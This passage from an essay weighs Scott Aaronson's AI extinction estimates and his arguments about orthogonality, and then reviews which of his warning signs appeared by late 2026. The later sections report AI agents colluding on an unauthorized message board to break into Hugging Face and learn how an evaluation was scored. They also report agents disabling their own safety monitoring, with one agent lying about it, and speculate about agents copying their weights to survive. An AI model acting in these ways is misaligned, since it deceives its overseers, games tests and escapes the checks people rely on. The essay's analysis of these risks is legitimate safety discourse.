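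The March forecast is consistent with the earlier 8% if the AI race would be a central cause in no more than about a quarter of the extinctions in which AI plays some part. But reconciling them this way depends almost entirely on how a central cause differs from a lesser one, which Aaronson never specified.

By December 2023, people on Twitter were ridiculing Aaronson for the 2% estimate and for saying, in a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, that superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. He replied in *On being wrong about AI* that the 2% applied to the classic scenario of a paperclip maximizer or something like it. He gave a "much higher" probability, without a figure, for an existential catastrophe in which AI was somehow causally involved.

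He presented this as correcting the record, but it changed the estimate. The March wording covered any extinction in which the AI race was a central cause, including one people caused by misusing AI. In November he had said that misuse was far more likely than a paperclip maximizer. If that was right, a total of 2% left less than 1% for the paperclip maximizer, and 2% for the paperclip maximizer alone would have put the total above 4%.

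The December post also gives a half-joking derivation of the 2%. Aaronson claimed to have taken the geometric mean of the 50% that his friends in Yudkowsky's circle might consider sane and the 0.1% that all his other friends might. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which here is about 2.2%. He said this method ensured that both camps would sneer at him equally.

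An ordinary average of the two figures would have been about 25%. The geometric mean is much lower because it averages orders of magnitude, which gives the sceptics most of the influence. If his pessimistic friends had been certain of doom, the result would have risen only to 3.2%, but if the others had said 1% instead of 0.1%, it would have risen to 7%. The recipe isn't a serious method, but in March he had seriously admitted something similar, that the best he could do might be to base his probability on other subjective ones and end up with made-up numbers.

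All this makes Aaronson's place in the comparisons of the time hard to interpret. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander listed several people's estimates in a March 2023 essay, read out on the SSC Podcast (2023). Aaronson's was the lowest at 2%, just below the philosopher William MacAskill's 3%. The median machine learning researcher in a survey said 5 to 10%, Christiano said 10 to 20%, and Alexander put the average person working on alignment at about 30% and Yudkowsky above 90%. The 8% implied by Aaronson's November comment would have placed him within the survey's 5 to 10% range.

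### Many causes

In the interview, Aaronson described AI as one more part of a "stew of worries" that also included climate change, drought, nuclear weapons, pandemics and the return of authoritarian government. He thought that if anyone found a cheap solution to climate change, AI would probably have helped.

Aaronson's example of tangled causes was the 2016 American presidential election. He wrote that Donald Trump might never have won without Facebook's recommendation algorithm, but that most people would not call the algorithm the most important reason for his victory. If civilization ended, he expected AI to play a similar part, and he pictured survivors around a fire still arguing about how much AI had to do with it. In December he imagined opinion pieces from humanity's last day, including one about whether a president, a dictator or "AdvisorBot-4" had decided to launch the missiles.

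Survivors don't belong in an argument about extinction, but a bigger problem is that spreading the blame over many causes reduces AI's share of it without making the catastrophe any less likely. Suppose that AI raised the chance of a war that kills everyone from 5% to 10%, by making governments more suspicious and weapons faster. Even if AI ranked only fourth or fifth among the causes of the war, it would still have added five percentage points to the risk of extinction, more than twice Aaronson's 2% estimate.

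Aaronson did not estimate how much AI changes the total risk of existential catastrophe, which anyone deciding whether to build it needs to know. He said only that even before AI he had put the chance of such a catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, and that the rise of AI had certainly not lowered it.

Kokotajlo had already objected that misaligned AI was a much larger danger than the other causes. In February, Aaronson had accepted that if someone believes AI is likely to wipe out humanity, nothing else is relevant to them. So the many-causes view can't by itself justify a low estimate for a hostile superintelligence, because it is only plausible to someone who already has a low estimate.

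### Whether learning improves goals

Aaronson's most ambitious argument was against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The paperclip maximizer depends on this thesis, since it requires an AI far cleverer than Einstein to keep caring only about paperclips. In geometry, orthogonal directions are at right angles, so moving along one makes no progress along the other. Aaronson said that in practice he believed at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". On this view, great intelligence can exist without good goals, as in brilliant people who care mostly about heroin, but normally only after something has separated the two.

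Aaronson drew his first evidence from education, which he thought had on the whole improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. It had widened their sympathies and helped to end slavery and emancipate women. He granted that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, who built nuclear weapons for Pakistan, had never learned how. He argued that a paperclip maximizer would need to understand moral philosophy better than any human to deceive people, yet never use that understanding to question its own directive. He acknowledged that this was possible but denied that it was trivial.

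His second piece of evidence was the Second World War, which he called a civilization-scale test of the thesis. He argued that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer and more thoughtful people. He named fifteen scientists on the Allied side and dismissed most of the professors who became Nazis as resentful mediocrities, with a few exceptions, including Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan. He called this perhaps his best reason for optimism.

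Readers found the history selective. One pointed to Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, founders of modern statistics who promoted eugenics, and to Fritz Haber, the chemist who developed poison gas for Germany in the First World War. Another noted that the Red Army did most of the fighting against the Nazis, for a dictator who had purged his own intellectuals. Aaronson replied to the first reader that, in his experience, kindliness did not correlate with intelligence or education, but the ability to make morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations did.

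The war is also a poor test because many of the scientists on his list were Jews whom the Nazis had driven out or would have murdered. Their choice of side is weak evidence of whether intelligence improves a person's goals.

In the comments on Aaronson's post, Yudkowsky raised an objection that applies even if the history is right. All the evidence comes from humans, who share most of their emotions and, in recent times, much of their culture. Learning may move people towards similar values because they start from similar places. Yudkowsky allowed that a paperclip maximizer might reflect on itself, but he thought reflection could stop at many different points, where a mind examines its goals and sees no reason, by its own standards, to change them. A mind that starts out very different from a human one may therefore settle on very different goals.

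Aaronson's answer narrowed his claim considerably, to the minds people are likely to build. He expected these to resemble GPT and to learn about the world and about what they ought to do "as part of the same package". He had never denied that paperclip-maximizing superintelligences are possible. To the objection that his evidence came from humans, he asked where else it could come from when he was only introspecting and blogging. He thought people could learn far less about future AI by sitting and thinking than Yudkowsky believed they could.

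Another commenter asked why, in that case, he was so confident that AI would share human values. Aaronson said he was far from confident. His analogies only lowered his probability that AI would destroy the world to the point where he could not compare it with the probability that AI would save it.

The narrower claim is more plausible, but it no longer depends on intelligence improving anyone's goals. A language model picks up human moral ideas because its makers train it on human writing and then reward it for being helpful. A commenter who shared some of Aaronson's moral realism, the view that there are moral truths to discover, saw no mathematical reason for a learning machine to tend towards morality unless its training pointed it there. He expected a more intelligent machine simply to understand better whatever its training had rewarded. If he was right, the odds depend on how well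 the companies do the training, and Aaronson's examples from history help little in estimating that.

The argument continued for some time after the 2% estimate. In a piece titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson recommended the book of the same name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He was about to debate its thesis with Soares at a conference, and said that the least he could do was update his views.

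### Systems without a single goal

The paperclip maximizer scenario also depends on an AI pursuing one fixed objective. Aaronson said that ChatGPT's goal could be described as being friendly, helpful and inoffensive, as predicting the next token as accurately as possible, as both, or as neither. Future systems might likewise have partial or changeable goals, or goals that look different at different levels of description. He thought that if one of those goals was to pursue and apply wisdom, it would rule out harvesting the iron in people's blood for paperclips.

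Boaz Barak supported Aaronson in the comments. He saw no reason to expect an AI to be both superintelligent and obsessed with a single goal, when even the much weaker systems of the day did not fit that description. He added that if AI systems stuck to whatever objective people gave them, reducing the risk would be much easier.

Barak also doubted that an AI could pretend to be obedient until it was ready to take over. He expected AI to be no more reliable at deception than at image recognition. More than ten years after the breakthrough in that field, AI still mislabelled some images in embarrassing ways, despite training on huge amounts of data for the task.

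That is a reason to expect failed attempts, and it fits Aaronson's description to Filan of an AI gradually learning to deceive. But an AI that deceives imperfectly could still succeed if the people watching it miss its lapses or explain them away.

A mixture of goals isn't necessarily safe either. In his comment, Yudkowsky had already allowed for an AI that maximizes a strange and complicated set of things, "none-of-which-is-Goodness". Paperclips are only the most memorable example. An AI with a hundred half-formed aims could still find people in the way of most of them. It would help if at least one strong aim were concern for people, which was the point in dispute under the orthogonality thesis.

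### An emotional answer

Aaronson called his remaining reason an emotional answer to an emotional question. On a trip to the Bay Area, friends from Yudkowsky's circle had praised his safety work at OpenAI and asked why he didn't seem sadder and more defeated.

Aaronson tried restating his friends' fears in words a medieval peasant could follow: an alien might soon become much smarter than us, and even if it has always been friendly, it may be waiting for its moment, so we should destroy it first unless we can shackle it. This sounded to him like the reasoning of bullies who stuff clever children into lockers and, at the extreme, of antisemites and of dictators who sent intellectuals to the fields. He had been bullied at school himself, and had dropped out and started college at 15. He described his whole life as a stick in the eye of people who fear other people's intellect. Now his friends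 were asking him to fear a mind because it was alien and smart, before it had harmed anyone.

He knew the comparison was weak, and joked that Yudkowsky could list thirty differences before getting out of bed. A commenter, dankane, pointed out an important one, that people who decide not to build a certain AI are no more attacking anyone than a couple who decide not to have children because they are unsure how things would turn out. Aaronson replied that preventing nerds from existing was less bad than killing them but still bad, and that the Nazis would have been evil even if they had only sterilized Jews. Dankane answered that sterilization is wrong because it takes away people's freedom to have children, and nobody loses that freedom when a company decides not to build an AI.

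Dankane was right about this, and Aaronson's feelings about bullies don't affect how likely an AI is to kill people anyway. But they help explain why he was reluctant to treat intelligence itself as a threat, and why he placed the burden of proof on those who did. He wrote that if the future really was a losing war against an alien, he did not yet know whose side he was on, and would at least like to hear the alien's version.

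### Whether 2% is low enough

Mowshowitz thought a Faust parameter of 2% was an acceptable risk, perhaps even a low one, in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He objected only that the real risk was much higher. Others found the number appalling. One reader asked Aaronson whether he would bet his children's lives at those odds. Aaronson replied that he also had to consider the chance that the answers would let his children live for millions of years, or save them from whatever would otherwise have killed them.

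He had defined the parameter as the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge, but in that reply he defended it as a risk worth taking for longer lives. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, not counting the generations that would never be born. Accepting that risk out of curiosity is very different from accepting it to escape other dangers.

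In February, Aaronson had warned that excessive caution can also do great harm. The activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but by making plants slow and expensive to build, they increased fossil fuel use and helped create the climate crisis. He wanted people who opposed AI to consider that they might be making the same kind of mistake.

Alexander answered with the Kelly criterion, a gambler's rule for deciding how much to stake. Gamblers who bet everything they own each time will eventually lose it all, even when the odds are in their favour. In his view, most new technologies are good bets with limited stakes, including nuclear power, because the world can recover from a bad reactor, but developing a technology that might kill everyone means betting everything. The danger grows with repetition even at Aaronson's 2%, since a civilization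 that took that risk of extinction 35 times would be slightly more likely than not to die out.

The rule assumes that the gambler can keep some money safely out of the bet, and Aaronson did not think humanity had a safe reserve like that. He had put the chance of existential catastrophe well above 2% even without AI, so refusing AI was also a gamble. But that favours building AI only if it would remove more danger than it adds, and he had told dankane that he didn't know how to make that comparison.

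## What he said would change his mind, and what happened by late 2026

Filan asked Aaronson what could make him much more or less worried about AI. Aaronson said his views had already changed a lot. He had not foreseen how much AI would improve when companies simply scaled it up, and ten years earlier he would not have imagined leaving quantum computing for a year to work on AI safety. He then described what would frighten him, what would make him side with Yudkowsky and what would reassure him.

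### The conditions

Aaronson told Filan that he would be more scared once an AI was "actually deceiving humans for some purpose of its own", copying itself over the internet or covering its tracks. He expected such an event to change the whole debate, because everyone would see that the danger was no longer science fiction. The nearest thing in early 2023 was that GPT, if asked, would discuss how it would hack its own server, just as it would discuss any other subject.

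He also wanted people to decide in advance which harms should alarm them and how to respond, so he was planning a blog post on the harms to expect, such as a suicide after conversations with a chatbot or a terrorist attack planned with a model's help. About 100 million people were using ChatGPT at the time, and he believed that no one had yet died because of a language model. News of a suicide like the one he described emerged soon after the recording.

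It would take more for Aaronson to join Yudkowsky's camp. He imagined a measure on which smarter AIs and smarter people scored noticeably better. People would have to be able to recognize a score higher than any human's, and some still higher score would have to be dangerous. Chess fails as a measure of danger, since computers had been superhuman at it for 25 years without alarming anyone. He thought open mathematical problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, might come a little closer, because people can recognize a solution they can't find. He also mentioned tests of hacking and deception.

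If people could extrapolate from such scores that a larger model would reach a range they had already decided was dangerous, Aaronson would want to "slam the brakes". Anyone in business, government or science could follow that argument, and he could clearly imagine it turning him into a doomer. If the scores instead began rising sharply without warning, he would mourn for civilization, but he doubted that anyone could have persuaded the world to stop in time.

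Aaronson said he would feel better if AI became more powerful and more common but remained a collection of tools, with no more intent to plot against people than Microsoft Excel. He said this would not reassure Yudkowsky, who could reply that the tools were biding their time. Aaronson wanted evidence of that before he worried more.

By December 2026, events had satisfied some of these conditions and not others:

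| Condition | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI deceives people for a purpose of its own | Partly met |
| An AI covers its tracks | Partly met |
| An AI copies itself across the internet | Not shown |
| AI reaches superhuman scores that people can still check | Met in mathematics |
| Scores head into a range agreed in advance to be dangerous | Partly met in hacking |
| AI remains a set of tools | Not met |

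### Deception, concealment and copying

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

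Aaronson had told Filan that GPT would play a spy on request but had no desire to help the spy's country. Playing a part on request doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face. But wanting to know how a test works is a narrow aim, and it probably came from the task and from training that rewards high scores. It's much less ambitious than the secret plan for world domination that the Orthodox fear, though even a narrow aim can lead an agent to break into someone else's computers.

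The clearest lie came to light in October, when OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. By weakening monitoring and then denying it, the agent covered its tracks in the ordinary sense. But nobody knows why it lied, so it is unclear whether it had a purpose of its own.

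There is much less to report about copying. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) did not think the world was anywhere close to agents that hack into a company's core systems and move their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to other machines to survive. But he thought it entirely possible, and suspected that the main obstacle was the care AI companies take to protect their trade secrets. If he is right, the lack of a known case is better evidence of the companies' security than of what the agents would do if they could.

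Aaronson was largely right that such events would change the debate. According to Ronacher, a warning that AI might kill everyone spread widely in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the leading companies to pace their progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they wanted to do the same. But Ronacher strongly opposed Amodei's proposal despite sharing many of his concerns, so even people who agreed on the facts disagreed about what to do.

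The hope that AI would remain a set of tools failed because people wanted AI to run errands for them, as Aaronson had said they would. Many people still use AI as a tool, but Ronacher observed that OpenAI and Anthropic ran so many agents that they could apparently be completely unaware of what the agents were doing.

### Mathematics as a warning sign

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, which went far beyond what most people expected. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) listed about a dozen and thought any one of them could have been the result of the year in its area. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove it for as long as he had known her. She could not read the paper without an AI's help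 and called its central construction "some alien craziness".

In November, a startup used one of Anthropic's Claude models to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) said he was satisfied that it was true, awestruck, disappointed that people had not proved it first, and tired from the number of results he had yet to digest.

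On 20 November, Aaronson woke up to the news that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about prime numbers says that certain numbers, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on a single line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros all lie less than 1/2 away from the line. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recounted that someone at dinner the night before had asked him whether a proof by AI was still several years off. He advised against being sure of such things, since AI had already lowered that bound to 3/8.

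Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting by analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude had then "far outpaced" him. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean makes mathematics an even better measure than Aaronson had suggested, because people can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands it.

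P versus NP remained open, though AI was getting closer to resolving it. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP≠VNP, an algebraic counterpart that computer scientists had seen since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P≠NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had no idea whether a proof of P≠NP would follow the next day or in a year.

It is harder to say whether any of this signals danger. Yudkowsky thought it did, in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He wrote that for three decades people had named proving the Riemann hypothesis as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expected the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can definitely test, which unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. He compared the news to a private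 company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but was made by a process that might eventually produce weapons-grade uranium.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for tasks that people can check. Barak and Edelman had expected AI to do well at tasks whose results can be judged quickly, and a Lean proof is an extreme example. Aaronson made a similar qualification in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), writing that AI outperformed most humans at most intellectual tasks "well-defined enough to judge". Success at proofs is much weaker evidence of how well an AI could plan a company's strategy over ten years or win people's trust. But results in hacking and much of AI research can also be judged quickly, and progress in those areas could be dangerous even if the AI had no talent for long-range strategy.

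A single famous problem is also a poor basis for the curve Aaronson wanted, because its status changes only once, when someone solves it. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters a week earlier still expected the Riemann proof in 2035. The improvement from 1/2 to 3/8 was a sign of progress, but nobody could have extrapolated from it to a full proof that month.

### Hacking and the danger line

Hacking comes nearest to meeting Aaronson's condition for joining Yudkowsky's camp, because OpenAI had set a danger level for it. OpenAI rates its models' most dangerous abilities, and it gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating, "Critical", for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supported the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Both models had compromised the institute's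 hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run.

The test had important limits. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, the network had no deliberately planted weakness, and both models did original security research to get in.

OpenAI drew up its scale for its own products, whereas Aaronson wanted a line that business, government and scientists would all recognize. The scale also didn't lead to the brakes he imagined. People were already using GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with its safeguards on.

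The scores did not rise smoothly either. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on the network that both Astra models beat every time. No model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April. This jump looks more like the sharp turn that Aaronson feared nobody could act on.

METR's time horizons give a better curve. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had since reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in another year, to some 270 hours, or nearly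 seven working weeks.

That sum doesn't show the number of hours at which a model becomes dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thought that AI able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that it might not. The step from long software tasks to overthrowing governments is a judgement rather than an extrapolation. The difficulty METR mentions in its title is also a problem for Aaronson's condition, because a measure can't serve as an alarm if people can't keep scoring models on it as they improve.

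### Whether the warnings came gradually

The incidents of 2026 fit the order Aaronson had predicted, in which clumsy deception and limited harm come first. They also count against a scenario he had told Filan he found implausible, in which AI never tries to deceive anyone until it makes one brilliant move to take over the world.

The incidents are less reassuring about how much time people will have. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026), agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were attacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and the public learned in August that the situation was much worse than the company had implied. The three wrote the piece to mark the anniversary of a book arguing that AI will kill everyone, so they had good reason to stress the worst,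 but METR's figures support their account of the attack's scale.

In 2023, Aaronson judged that GPT was about as good at deception as a preschool child. A little over three years later, hundreds of agents were cooperating in an attack. That pace was neither FOOM nor its opposite by the limits he had proposed to Kokotajlo. It was gradual enough for people to see the early failures, but in October OpenAI was still describing new cases of agents interfering with its monitoring.

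People also see only the misbehaviour they catch, so clumsy deception by some agents doesn't show that all agents are clumsy. Later models may learn from published accounts of how earlier ones got caught.

### From thousands of years to the Singularity

Aaronson had admitted a large forecasting error well before these events. In the December 2023 post where he restated his 2% estimate, he withdrew his 2009 remark about thousands of years and wrote that he had been wrong not to take seriously the chance that AI would start to transform civilization within a decade or so.

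In partial defence, Aaronson said that Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence, but the advances came from making neural networks bigger. Hardly any experts had foreseen that, and Aaronson still knew of no principle from which he could have predicted it. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, agreed in the comments. He recalled that, based on the theory in 2010, such progress had seemed impossible with any method in the foreseeable future.

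But Aaronson also found a mistake in his reasoning. He had thought of "thousands of years" as expressing extreme uncertainty, but in practice he had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He concluded that nobody should use "radical ignorance as an excuse to default" to the guess that things will stay much as they are. He wrote that most of the world had made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020.

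The lesson also applies to his more recent statements. Eight months earlier, he had told Filan that he wanted evidence that seemingly helpful tools were secretly plotting before he would worry more, which again put the burden of proof on one side. His expectation that poor physical interfaces would severely limit AI for at least a century has the same weakness. He did not apply the lesson to either statement, and was tempted to give up predicting altogether.

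In the first comment under the post, the physicist Mark Srednicki wrote that he thought the 2009 position was still correct and that nothing suggested superhuman AI was anywhere close. He proposed as a benchmark that an AI rediscover an elementary proof of the prime number theorem, a result from the 1890s about how common primes are. Less than three years later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a much deeper statement about the same subject.

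In February 2026, Aaronson hosted Soares at the University of Texas at Austin for a talk and question session on the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. In the notice he posted the day before (2026), Aaronson called the book's title self-explanatory and offered no opinion on its argument. Inviting Soares shows that Aaronson thought students should hear the argument, but it is little evidence of how far he accepted it.

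He went much further that September, in a blog post that the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) excerpted in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Aaronson wrote that the Singularity, the point at which AI begins to change the world beyond recognition, seemed to have started already, though it was "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloaded the dishwasher, but he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. He thought that if he could send the past few weeks' news back twenty years, his younger self would call it the beginning of a Singularity.

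He also returned to the charge that worry about AI is a religion, which he had answered in 2022 with his joke about a Reform branch. This time he agreed that AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky comes across as a messianic prophet. But he thought people no longer had to rely on arguments and extrapolations and only had to believe the front page, now that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and dozens of other problems. Aaronson wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization in their lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong.

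### Importance without a new number

In the interview, Aaronson had denied that AI dominated his other worries. By September 2026, he no longer saw any real uncertainty that the rest of people's lives would mostly revolve around AI. He had conceded to the Orthodox side on which risks matter most, a question he had once used to distinguish Reform from Orthodox.

He wrote of "enormous uncertainty" and of whether people would succeed or fail at directing AI's power towards human flourishing. In November, he prayed that "at the bottom of this terrifying rollercoaster" would be a world he and his children would be glad to live in. He did not say that humanity would probably lose, and someone can believe that AI is the greatest challenge of the century while thinking that the odds of surviving it are good.

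Aaronson does not appear to have published a new P(doom) in the autumn of 2026. He did give odds on P≠NP, which he had lowered from 97% to 95% when AI refuted a related conjecture and then raised to 96% after the proof of VP≠VNP. Two days later, he wrote that the past week looked and felt much like the beginning of the Singularity as he had always imagined it. The Spanish blogger Alvy (2026) translated the line in *Singulari-ya*.

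Safety researchers' public replies to the September post are hard to find, and Tabarrok reproduced it without comment. But the post gives reason to question Aaronson's 2% estimate of March 2023, which could be low partly because he expected AI to be one cause among many. If he now thought AI central to even half of the ways humanity could die out, his earlier odds of extinction from any cause would imply a much higher figure. The 2% he later gave for a paperclip maximizer could stay the same, since it depends on an AI's goals rather than on how central AI is to the world.
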